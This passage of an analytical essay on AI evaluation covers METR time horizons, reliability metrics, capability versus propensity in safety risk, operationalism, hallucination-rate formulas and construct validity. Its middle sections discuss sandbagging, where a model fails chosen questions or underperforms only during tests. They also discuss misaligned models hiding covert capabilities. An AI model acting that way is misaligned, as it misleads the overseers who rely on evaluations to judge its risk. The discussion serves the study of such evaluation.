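The reply does not answer the objection about explanation. Even an excellent forecast of which items a model will fail does not identify the feature that causes the failures. Identifying it requires determining difficulty independently of the results, and Voudouris and colleagues agree that item response theory allows this. For example, in one kind of memory experiment, people try to remember a list while processing distracting material between the entries. Theory predicts that the task is harder when the distractors are the list entries themselves in a different order. An evaluator with a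 comparable theory of arithmetic could predict how hard a six-step problem with four-digit numbers should be, and the prediction could turn out to be wrong.

### A demand measured in human hours

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent is expected to complete at a given success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results.

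Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t),

where *t* is the human time, α reflects how well the agent does overall and β is how far the log odds of success fall each time the human time doubles. The logarithm on the left is the natural one. This is close to the Rasch formula, with β log₂(t) in place of the difficulty, and Nguyen and Fithian treat the method as item response theory tied to an external scale. By contrast, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also draws on item response theory, has no such scale. It can therefore combine many different benchmarks, but its units are harder to interpret.

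Suppose that a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours. It would be a mistake to trust it with any 27-hour task, since it should fail half of them. To find the horizon at a higher success rate *q*, write the equation once for 50% and once for *q* and subtract. The result is

t_q = t₅₀ × 2^(−log(q/(1 − q))/β).

For 80% success, the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural log of 4 is about 1.386. If β is 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration, dividing 1.386 by β gives about 2.31. The human time therefore has to halve about 2.31 times, from 27 hours to about 5.4 hours.

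| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds, if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 54 hours | 35% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 13.5 hours | 65% |
| 5.4 hours | 80% |
| 1 hour | 95% |
| 8 minutes | 99% |

With β = 1, the 80% horizon would be about 10 hours, so the 50% horizon alone does not determine how well the model does on shorter tasks. The last row is not very reliable even if β is right. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

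A time horizon uses the hours a human would need for a task to measure the task's difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can often write a program in one go. A model can also run for a long time without having a long time horizon. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could solve the problems in parallel. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An experienced employee might need much less time for a job that takes a newcomer 27 hours.

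#### How good is human time as a measure of difficulty?

METR's method follows the four steps more closely than an ordinary benchmark does. It specifies an agent, meaning a model together with the software that gives it tools and manages its work. The choice of software matters. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, succeeded significantly more often with one version of it than with another. The method also avoids circularity by measuring difficulty independently of how AI systems perform.

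The time people take on a task is less useful for identifying what makes it hard for a model, because that time reflects what makes the task hard for people, and the two may differ. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 was therefore consistent on most of these tasks, rather than having an even chance on each. Some feature that human time doesn't capture separated the tasks it could do from the ones it couldn't.

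Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI, using METR's older data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Overall, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grew from 3 to 30 minutes had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted held-out results better than the straight line did.

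The human times are uncertain, especially for long tasks. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes would raise the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The evidence is therefore much better for how fast these models are improving than for any model's exact horizon. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also affect the trend.

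The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR switched to the January set, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. METR had improved the tasks, and said that it was now measuring a slightly different quantity.

All these tasks have answers that a program can check. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore have a long time horizon on checkable tasks and still do badly at work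 that calls for judgment.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A 50% horizon sets a low bar for reliability, and other metrics set it lower or higher. Pass@k counts a success if at least one of *k* attempts is right, while pass^k requires all *k* to be right. If a model has a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt, its pass@4 is 99.99% and its pass^4 is about 66%. Neither figure is inherently the better measure of capability, because uses differ in how many attempts must succeed. Someone who wants a mathematical proof and can check proofs by computer may need only one good attempt, while someone who lets a model run a pharmacy needs all of them to be good.

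The strict aggregate that Kelly and colleagues used in *Humanity's First Exam* is a version of pass^k, applied to families of easy prompts.

Comparing the strict aggregate with simple accuracy gives a clue about the disposition behind the scores. If errors struck at random with equal probability on every prompt, a model with 96% accuracy would get all sixteen answers right 52% of the time (0.96¹⁶), and a model with 98% accuracy would do so 72% of the time. The five best models, whose simple accuracy was in that range, scored much higher than this on the strict aggregate, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. The models apparently have specific weaknesses rather than a small chance of error on every prompt. Similarly, GPT-5 always solved some of METR's tasks and always failed others of similar length.

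Users can remove random slips by asking the same question again and taking the majority answer, but this does little about a prompt that the model nearly always gets wrong. To explain those failures, an evaluator has to go back to the second of the four steps and work out what such prompts have in common.

### Low risk is not the same as good behavior

The distinction between demands and incentives matters most for safety, where a system may do no harm either because it does not try or because it cannot succeed. If *a* is the probability that a model attempts a harmful act and *s* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, the probability of harm is *a* × *s*, which can be low because either factor is low.

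Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment in its Claude models, meaning a tendency to act on aims the developers did not intend, is low. The report makes claims about both capability and tendency, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of it, so their review checks the reasoning but does not separately test the models.

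The two claims need separate evidence. If limited capability keeps the risk low, the absence of disasters is very weak evidence that the models are well behaved. Suppose one model would never attempt a particular harmful act, while another would always attempt it but succeed only 2% of the time. After one opportunity, the chance of seeing no harm is 100% with the first model and 98% with the second. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now give the first model a probability of 1/(1 + 0.98), or 50.5%. If attempts succeeded 90% of the time, the same observation would raise that probability to 91%.

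Many uneventful opportunities are better evidence than a few, as long as the attempts are independent. Failed attempts are also informative if somebody notices them, so seeing no attempts is stronger evidence when monitoring is good.

An explanation based on limited capability also goes out of date quickly as models improve. If *s* rises from 2% to 90% while *a* stays the same, the risk grows 45-fold, even though the model is no more inclined to do harm. An evaluator can study *a* directly by testing the model in situations where the harmful act would be easy for it and varying the incentives. If the model holds back in those situations, lack of skill cannot be the reason.

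### Abilities that do not show

If a model can explain how to make a dangerous chemical but refuses every request to do so, its probability of giving a correct answer is zero at every level of difficulty. Someone who reads the curve of probability against difficulty without considering incentives will conclude that the model lacks the capability.

Philosophers have a similar problem with the simple theory that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. A glass wrapped in thick packing is still fragile, even though it would not break. They say the packing *masks* the disposition. A filter on a chatbot works like the packing because it leaves the model unchanged. A refusal comes from the model itself, so evaluators cannot remove that mask just by testing the model without the filter.

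Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a machine learning model to have a capability?*, deal with this case more directly. Roughly, they say a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The refusing model has the capability, since it would succeed if it tried. Like the account of Voudouris and colleagues, this one concerns what would happen rather than what has happened. But Harding and Sharadin ask only whether a model would succeed if it tried, while Voudouris and colleagues ask for a whole curve of success against difficulty.

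The two accounts complement each other well. Voudouris and colleagues call capabilities and propensities conceptually independent, but an evaluator measuring a capability still has to consider incentives, because the curve must come from circumstances in which the model is trying. Harding and Sharadin's condition adds that requirement, while the curve represents ability as a matter of degree rather than a simple yes or no.

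Evaluators then need to tell whether a model is trying. If they excuse every failure by saying that the model did not try, no result could count against the claim that it has the capability, so they need independent evidence of effort. One source is how the model's success rate changes with difficulty. A model that has reached its limit usually solves easy problems and fails hard ones, so a model that fails even the easiest questions in one area, while doing well on harder questions in neighboring areas, is probably holding back. Another source is further training. If a handful of examples turns near-total failure into success, the model probably had most of the ability already, but if it takes thousands, the training itself may have created the ability.

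These signs are better at revealing open refusal than deliberate underperformance, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A model could sandbag by answering the easy questions correctly and failing everything above a chosen level. Its curve would look just like a weaker model's, and a model that recognizes tests might do this only during tests. So although repeated success on new problems is good evidence that a model has an ability, repeated failure is good evidence that it lacks the ability only if the model was trying.

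Voudouris and colleagues suggest measuring abilities that are too dangerous to test by extrapolating from performance on harmless tasks with the same structure, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without destroying it. A model's skill at planning the synthesis of harmless compounds might show how well it could plan the synthesis of a poison. The method avoids refusals, but it works only if the same features make both tasks hard. Voudouris and colleagues regard finding such features as the main scientific challenge, and no mature theory of them exists yet.

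Masking also weakens the argument that a model is too weak to do serious harm. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that its models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. A misaligned model would have a motive to hide those capabilities, so evidence of weakness is least trustworthy when a model is misaligned, which is also when its weakness matters most for safety.

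## Defining a property by its test, and naming a test after a property

An evaluator who cannot show that a test score reflects reasoning may instead define reasoning as that score. Psychologists tried this with intelligence. In 1923 Edwin Boring of Harvard wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. If the definition holds, the proxy and the target property are the same thing, so nobody can confuse them.

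People may define words as they like, so defining "reasoning" as a score on a reasoning test cannot be false. But most people who offer this definition also want to say things about reasoning that they could not say about a score, such as that it will help a model do scientific research.

### Why Bridgman tied concepts to measurements

The physicist Percy Bridgman gave the idea its best-known defense, for practical reasons. According to Hasok Chang's *Operationalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009), Bridgman created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. All the existing gauges broke down, so he had to invent new ones to measure the pressures he had reached. He came to distrust concepts in any range where nobody had a way to measure them.

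His other reason was Einstein's theory of relativity. Earlier physicists took for granted that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not. Einstein saw that judging this takes a different procedure from judging whether two events in one place are simultaneous, and that nobody had specified the procedure for distant events. He proposed sending light from each event to the point halfway between them and checking whether the beams arrive together. Bridgman thought physics would not have needed Einstein's revolution if physicists had always asked how they would measure what they were talking about.

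In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman wrote that a concept is nothing more than a set of operations, a view now known as *operationalism*. Measuring a table with a ruler and finding the distance to the moon by timing a beam of light are different operations, so strictly speaking they define different concepts, which need different names. Bridgman let scientists keep one name if the two procedures agree wherever both work, but he saw this agreement only as a "practical justification for retaining the same name".

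AI evaluators have reason to take Bridgman's rule seriously. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a particularly powerful harness, the software that gives a model its tools, and 63% with the benchmark's standard harness. Anyone who mentions "Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" without naming the harness is treating two operations as one. Bridgman would probably have noticed, since he wanted every detail of a procedure and even asked how someone measuring a moving street car should jump aboard with the meter stick.

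### What the definition costs

If a test defines a property, the test is automatically valid, and asking whether it is valid makes no sense. The philosopher Donald Gillies raised this objection to defining properties by their tests, and it is the most damaging one for benchmarks. For example, the PHYBench grader gave a correct answer zero because the answer had an unexpected form. If ability in physics is defined as the PHYBench score, the grader made no mistake and the model really had less ability. Evaluators who correct a faulty answer key therefore use the property's name to mean more than the score.

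The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that Bridgman's rule would give science a new concept for every procedure, without end. A strict operationalist could not say that a model had improved at anything between two editions of a benchmark, because the editions would measure different properties. Bridgman could reply that evaluators should run the same models on both editions and check whether the results agree. His demand for evidence is more reasonable in AI than Hempel's objection suggests, because nobody has well-tested laws linking different tests of reasoning, like the laws physicists have for different ways of measuring length.

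Bridgman himself accepted that physicists need some concepts they can't measure directly, such as the stress inside a solid body. He asked only that the theory as a whole connect to measurement somewhere, which means that the meaning of "stress" is not a set of operations. He never settled what counts as an operation. The physicist Henry Margenau pointed out that the rule excludes almost nothing if calculations on paper count, and too much if only laboratory procedures do. By 1938 Bridgman admitted that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

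Philosophers today defend more modest versions of operationalism. Uljana Feest treats an operational definition as a provisional tool for research. The psychologist Edward Tolman, for example, measured hunger in rats by the time since they last ate, without denying that hunger is a feeling. Chang recommends operational thinking mainly to guard against extending a concept to new situations without procedures to support it. Elina Vessonen, in *Respectful Operationalism* (2021), holds roughly that researchers may define a psychological attribute by a test if the test fits what people commonly take the attribute to involve.

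None of these versions helps the evaluator who "just means the score", because each leaves room to ask whether the score comes from a good test of the property, which is the question the evaluator wanted to avoid.

### The meter stick

Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) distinguishes between giving a word's meaning and *fixing its reference*. Suppose someone introduces the word "meter" by pointing to a stick in Paris and saying that one meter is the length of that stick at that moment. The stick might have been longer than a meter at that moment, since someone could have heated it beforehand. Saying so would be a contradiction if the definition gave the meaning of "one meter". Kripke concluded that the definition only fixes the phrase's reference. It uses the stick to pick out a certain length, and "one meter" refers to that length even when people describe situations in which the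 stick is longer or shorter.

Physicists later replaced the stick with a wavelength of light, and then with the distance light travels in a fixed fraction of a second. Strict operationalism implies that they adopted a new concept each time, whereas on Kripke's view they found better ways of picking out very nearly the same length.

A researcher can use a test to specify what a word refers to, for example by saying, "By reasoning I mean whatever ability accounts for people's success on these problems." This definition is legitimate, but it makes the score evidence of reasoning rather than reasoning itself, because a model that had memorized the answers would score well without having the ability.

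An evaluator has to choose whether "reasoning" means the test score or the ability behind it. If it means the score, a model with a high score reasons well by definition, but saying so adds nothing to the score. If it means the ability, the claim is interesting but needs evidence. The definition seems to make the claim both certain and interesting only when the evaluator switches between the two meanings.

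A test is worse than a stick at fixing what a word refers to. A stick has one length at a time, but a high score may come from skill, memory of the training data or familiarity with the format. If the mix of causes differs between models, there may be no single ability for the word to refer to.

### How scientists corrected the thermometer

An evaluator who treats a test as the final authority gives up the chance to correct it with a better one, as the history of temperature shows. People first judged heat by touch, and they trusted early thermometers partly because the liquid usually rose when things felt hotter. Later they trusted the thermometer over their hands. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cooler to the first hand than to the second, even though a thermometer shows a single temperature.

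Thermometers filled with different liquids can give different readings at the same temperature, even when they are calibrated the same way. Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes marking the freezing and boiling points of water as 0 and 100 on each thermometer and dividing the space between them evenly. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one less than 30. A scientist would already need to know the temperature to find out which liquid expands evenly with it.

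In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. If a type of thermometer is correct, all thermometers of that type must agree, so he checked whether they did. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, so they could not all be right. Air thermometers passed the test, agreeing closely even when he filled them with air at different densities. This did not prove that they were right, since they could all share the same error.

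William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of ideal heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. He and James Joule forced gases through a porous plug and measured the small change in temperature. From this they calculated how far an air thermometer departs from the theoretical scale. They had to measure the change with ordinary thermometers, but this circularity causes little error when the correction is small. If a correction is 1% of the reading and the thermometer used to find it is off by 1%, the resulting error is about 0.01% of the reading.

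Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". Scientists used an imperfect measure to develop a theory and then used the theory to correct the measure. If "temperature" had meant only the reading on a mercury thermometer, Thomson and Joule would have been defining a new property rather than correcting the measurement of an existing one.

#### Wedgwood's kilns

Scientists could criticize a temperature scale even in a range where they had no trustworthy thermometer. The 18th-century potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the temperature of his kilns, which were hot enough to vaporize mercury. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he noticed that clay shrinks at such temperatures and assumed that the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature. He used the expansion of silver to convert his scale to Fahrenheit, which put his air furnace at 21,877°F.

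The chemist John Daniell objected that Wedgwood's results could not be right. Wedgwood's scale put the melting point of silver at four and a half times the temperature of a full red heat, yet anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red. The scale also put the melting point of cast iron more than 5,000 degrees above the heat at which iron can be welded, although welding is the beginning of melting. Cast iron melts at roughly 2,200°F, but the scale put its melting point near 18,000°F.

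Daniell based his objections on how long things took to melt and how much fuel they needed, so "temperature" had a meaning in the kiln beyond any way of measuring it. Some theorists think such meaning comes from a concept's nomological network, which is the set of its expected relations to other properties and observations. An evaluator who gives a model a test of human knowledge, or uses a test of short tasks to judge work that lasts months, needs checks like Daniell's that do not depend on the test.

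### The substitution test

To check whether someone uses a property's name to mean only the score, a critic can replace the name in every later claim with an exact description of what the evaluators did and counted, then see which claims are still true. If the name and the description mean the same thing, the replacement cannot change whether a claim is true.

Suppose model A gave the right final answer to 80% of a set of competition mathematics problems and model B to 70%, and a company reports these scores as "reasoning".

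| Claim | After substitution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A reasons better than B. | A gave more right answers to these problems than B. | Survives |
| A solved this problem because it reasons well. | A solved this problem because it solves 80% of these problems. | No longer explains anything |
| A reasons well, so it can check the logic of a contract. | A solves 80% of these problems, so it can check the logic of a contract. | Needs evidence linking the two |

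A claim that fails the substitution test may still be true. "The child's temperature is 39°C, so she may be ill" becomes "The column in the thermometer reached the mark for 39, so she may be ill". The conclusion still looks reasonable, but only because doctors have found that such readings go with illness. The test shows where an argument needs a link between the measurement and the conclusion, which has to come from other evidence.

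The test also does not apply to reports of what people think. "Investors believe that A reasons well" can be true while "Investors believe that A solves 80% of these problems" is false, because the investors have never heard of the problems and not because of anything to do with measurement.

The idea goes back at least to *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), in which the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and so assumed what they were supposed to show. He advised them to call such a part "G0034" and see whether they could convince anyone that it did some part of understanding. He also thought the name of the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, had caused needless excitement, and suggested "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

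A description works better than a meaningless label for a metric, because it preserves what the evaluators know. McDermott's advice now also applies to benchmarks. Developers test language models on benchmarks with names at least as ambitious as "UNDERSTAND", even though the models contain no part with that label. For example, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, although omniscience means knowing everything.

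### One name for two things, and two names for one

The labels on tests encourage two mistakes that psychologists call the jingle and jangle fallacies. The *jingle fallacy*, which Edward Thorndike discussed in 1904, is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. In 1927, Truman Kelley described the *jangle fallacy*, which is assuming that two things are different because their names differ. His main example was "intelligence" and "achievement" tests, which he thought measured largely the same thing.

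Bridgman's rule guards against jingle by giving every procedure its own name, but this makes jangle more likely. The substitution test is also better at catching jingle than jangle, because writing out two different descriptions shows that they differ, while jangle is caught only if the descriptions match. The 45 questionnaires that Plisiecki and colleagues gave to models differed in both names and questions, and how much they overlapped became clear only from the models' answers.

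"Hallucination rate" is an example of jingle. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%. That month Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported a hallucination rate of 51% for the same model. The figures come from different tests, so they do not contradict each other. Both had fallen, OpenAI's from 12.2% for the previous model and Artificial Analysis's from 92%.

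OpenAI briefly changed its figure to 2% and then changed it back. The company told Forlini it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available model's performance. But two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told her that the model's technical documentation gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Outsiders cannot apply the substitution test to OpenAI's rate because they have no description to substitute.

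### What a hallucination rate of 59% means

Artificial Analysis does publish a definition. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current edition of the benchmark, gives the rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted).

The denominator leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November. This means that it gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it did not get right, and a partial answer or none to the rest, not that 59% of all its answers were false.

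To find how often a model gives a false answer, a reader also needs its accuracy. If *a* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly and *h* is its hallucination rate, the share of all questions that it answers wrongly is

*h*(1 − *a*).

Suppose one model has an accuracy of 70% and a hallucination rate of 59%. It answers 0.59 × 0.30, or about 18%, of the questions wrongly. Another model has an accuracy of 30% and a hallucination rate of 40%, so it answers 0.40 × 0.70, or 28%, wrongly. The first model makes fewer false statements even though its hallucination rate is higher.

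The same reversal occurs between two real models. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so readers can calculate missing figures from the published ones. The table combines figures from that page with figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). "About" marks the calculated figures, and the last column excludes partial answers.

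| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of all right or wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | about 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | about 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% | about 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | about 4% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers. Because the published figures are rounded, Fable's rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%, but even 51% is higher than Opus's rate.

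Each column measures something different. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the model gives the right answer. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly. The fourth column is the share of all questions that get a false answer. The last is the share of the answers given that are false, which matters most to a person deciding whether to believe one.

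Artificial Analysis did not give GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy in its text, but wrote that only Fable 5.2 was more accurate. That puts its accuracy between about 65% and 79%, so it answered between about 12% and 20% of all the questions wrongly. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 50% in October. Even though the rate rose to 59%, the newer model makes fewer false statements than its predecessor if the share of questions it does not answer correctly has shrunk by more than about 15%.

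#### Learning more and scoring worse

The rate can even get worse when a model only improves. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%. It then learns the answers to the 20 questions it declined and changes in no other way. It now gets 80 right and 20 wrong, so its rate is 20/20, or 100%, although it makes as many false statements as before.

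This could affect a model's overall ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine benchmarks in its Intelligence Index, giving accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5%. If non-hallucination is 100% minus the hallucination rate, learning 20 facts would lower the imaginary model's contribution to its index score by half a point, from 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 to 8 + 0 = 8.

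A low hallucination rate does not show that a model knows much, either. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The company describes the rate as a model's tendency to guess when it does not know the answer, which is reasonable to measure. But the formula counts every wrong answer as a guess, even when the model has learned something false, and it leaves out lucky guesses, which raise accuracy instead. The rate also covers different questions for each model, about a fifth of the benchmark for Fable 5.2 and about half for Gemini 4 Argon. The fifth that Fable misses is probably harder on average than the half Gemini misses.

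In Voudouris and colleagues' terms, a tendency to guess is a propensity, so an evaluator should hold the demands fixed and vary the incentives. For example, the evaluator could ask about invented people and places, so that no model could know the answers and the right response would always be to decline. The evaluator could then vary the penalty for mistakes stated in the instructions and record how often each model still answers.

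## Three accounts of what makes a measurement valid

The substitution test leaves open what would link a score to a property. Psychologists have given three main answers. Some hold that the score must behave as the theory of the property predicts. Others hold that evidence must support each step from the score to its use. Still others hold that the property must exist and that differences in it must cause differences in the score. The same benchmark can pass on one account and fail on another.

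### Does the score behave as the theory predicts?

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) was written for psychologists who had nothing trustworthy to check their tests against. An employer who picks workers with a block puzzle can compare the scores with the workers' later output. A psychologist testing for rigidity of character might compare the scores with psychiatrists' ratings, but the ratings may be no better than the test. In one of the paper's examples, a psychiatrist calls an easygoing patient rigid partly because the patient straightened a blotter on the desk.

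Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. They called the whole system of laws a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. Some of the laws link constructs to one another, and some must link constructs to things people can observe. To test a measure, a researcher derives predictions from the network and checks whether the scores fit them.

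Suppose that scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. A researcher can use the scores to predict sweating without any theory, but to claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety, they must rule out other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. It would help if the scores also correlated with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and if patients with anxiety disorders scored higher than other people. It would help just as much if the scores did not correlate with the students' career aims, since a measure of ambition should correlate with them.

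A correlation can also be too high. An item on an intelligence test that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, because it would measure little besides their age.

On this account, validity is a matter of degree, and researchers can sometimes put limits on it. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores is unrelated to creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory problem that takes some creativity, a tentative lower limit for creativity's share is 0.60², or 36%. Creativity's share would then lie between 36% and 84%.

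People who accept different networks will disagree about which tests are valid. If one psychologist counts only physical assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the other that it does not. The method also takes a lot of work. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers carry it out, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

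### Does evidence support each step?

Samuel Messick defined validity in 1989 as "an integrated evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on scores (quoted in Larroulet Philippi's 2020 *Valid for What?*). He counted the consequences of using the scores as part of validity. The 2014 edition of the main American testing standards, quoted in the textbook chapter *Validity*, has a similar definition. Cronbach and Meehl had earlier taken a partly similar view, writing that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

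Michael Kane turned the idea into a procedure, which he restated in 2013. The evaluator writes down the steps from a performance to a decision and then looks for evidence for each. If a hospital wants to let a model advise patients because it did well on a medical exam, the steps might be:

1. The marks correctly reflect the quality of the model's answers.
2. The model would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
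3. A model that does well on such questions also gives good advice to real patients.
4. Advice of that quality is good enough for the hospital to use.

A single weak step is enough to undermine the decision, and small doubts add up. If each of the four steps independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

### Does the property cause the score?

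Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes.

Borsboom treats validity as a fact about the world rather than a judgment about evidence. His dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, separates validity from *validation*, the work of finding out whether a test is valid. A test can be valid before anyone has validated it, just as a claim can be true before anyone has evidence for it.

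He argues that correlations, however high, cannot define validity. The loudness of thunder may correlate perfectly with the brightness of lightning, because both depend on the size of the electrical discharge and how far away it is. The loudness is then a good proxy for the brightness, but not a valid measure of it. An evaluator who accepts the causal account can therefore still use proxies as evidence.

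Borsboom also doubts that a network can identify a single property. If "intelligence" means whatever correlates positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behavior, many things other than intelligence fit. Drawing on Kripke, he argues that the word has to refer to something real rather than to whatever satisfies a description.

Borsboom claims only that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their scores, not that one person's intelligence causes that person's score. He also rejects the usual principle that an unreliable test cannot be valid. A thermometer whose readings jump around by several degrees still responds to temperature, so it is a valid but poor instrument.

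### One benchmark, three verdicts

Suppose a company reports its models' scores on MATH, a set of competition math problems, as a measure of "reasoning". An evaluator who accepts the network account would first write down how reasoning should relate to other things we can observe. For example, models with higher scores should do better on logic puzzles, and changing the numbers in a problem should have little effect on the scores. On the inferential account of Messick and Kane, the evaluator would ask what the company wants to use the score for. On the causal account, the evaluator would ask whether the models differ in their ability to reason and whether those differences affect their scores.

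The table gives the verdicts in three imaginary situations.

| Situation | Network account | Inferential account | Causal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores differ only because developers trained some models on the answers to MATH and to the logic puzzles. | Passes if the evaluator checks only that correlation; fails with new puzzles | Fails for any use that involves new problems | Fails |
| Differences in reasoning affect the scores slightly, but most of the variation comes from how well models follow the answer format. | Probably fails, because the expected correlations are weak | Fails for most uses | Passes |
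| In a trial, the score predicts how accurately models mark homework, but nobody knows why. | Undecided, because one relation is not much of a network | Passes for marking similar homework | Valid or not, but nobody knows which |

A bad test can most easily satisfy the causal account, since a slight effect is enough. Under the inferential account, a use of a benchmark can be justified without settling whether the benchmark measures reasoning. A bad test can also easily seem to satisfy the network account if an evaluator looks only at a few correlations, but Cronbach and Meehl also recommended experiments, such as coaching people for a test. If the coaching improves their scores but not their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. A model that has trained on a benchmark's answers is much like a coached pupil.

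### Freiesleben's case for networks

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that the network account suits research on language models best. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. When people hear that a model can reason, they expect what they would expect of a person who reasons well, including related abilities. Researchers who use the word therefore need to justify it.
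2. The causal account requires the ability to exist inside the model and to cause its scores. For complex abilities such as reasoning, nobody has strong evidence of this.
3. The inferential account explains how to justify conclusions from a score, but offers little help in deciding what reasoning is. Kane himself thought that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network.
4. A network gives "reasoning" a meaning through its relations to other abilities and to tasks, without assuming that a separate thing called reasoning exists in the model.
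5. So the network account is the best guide for current research on what models can do.

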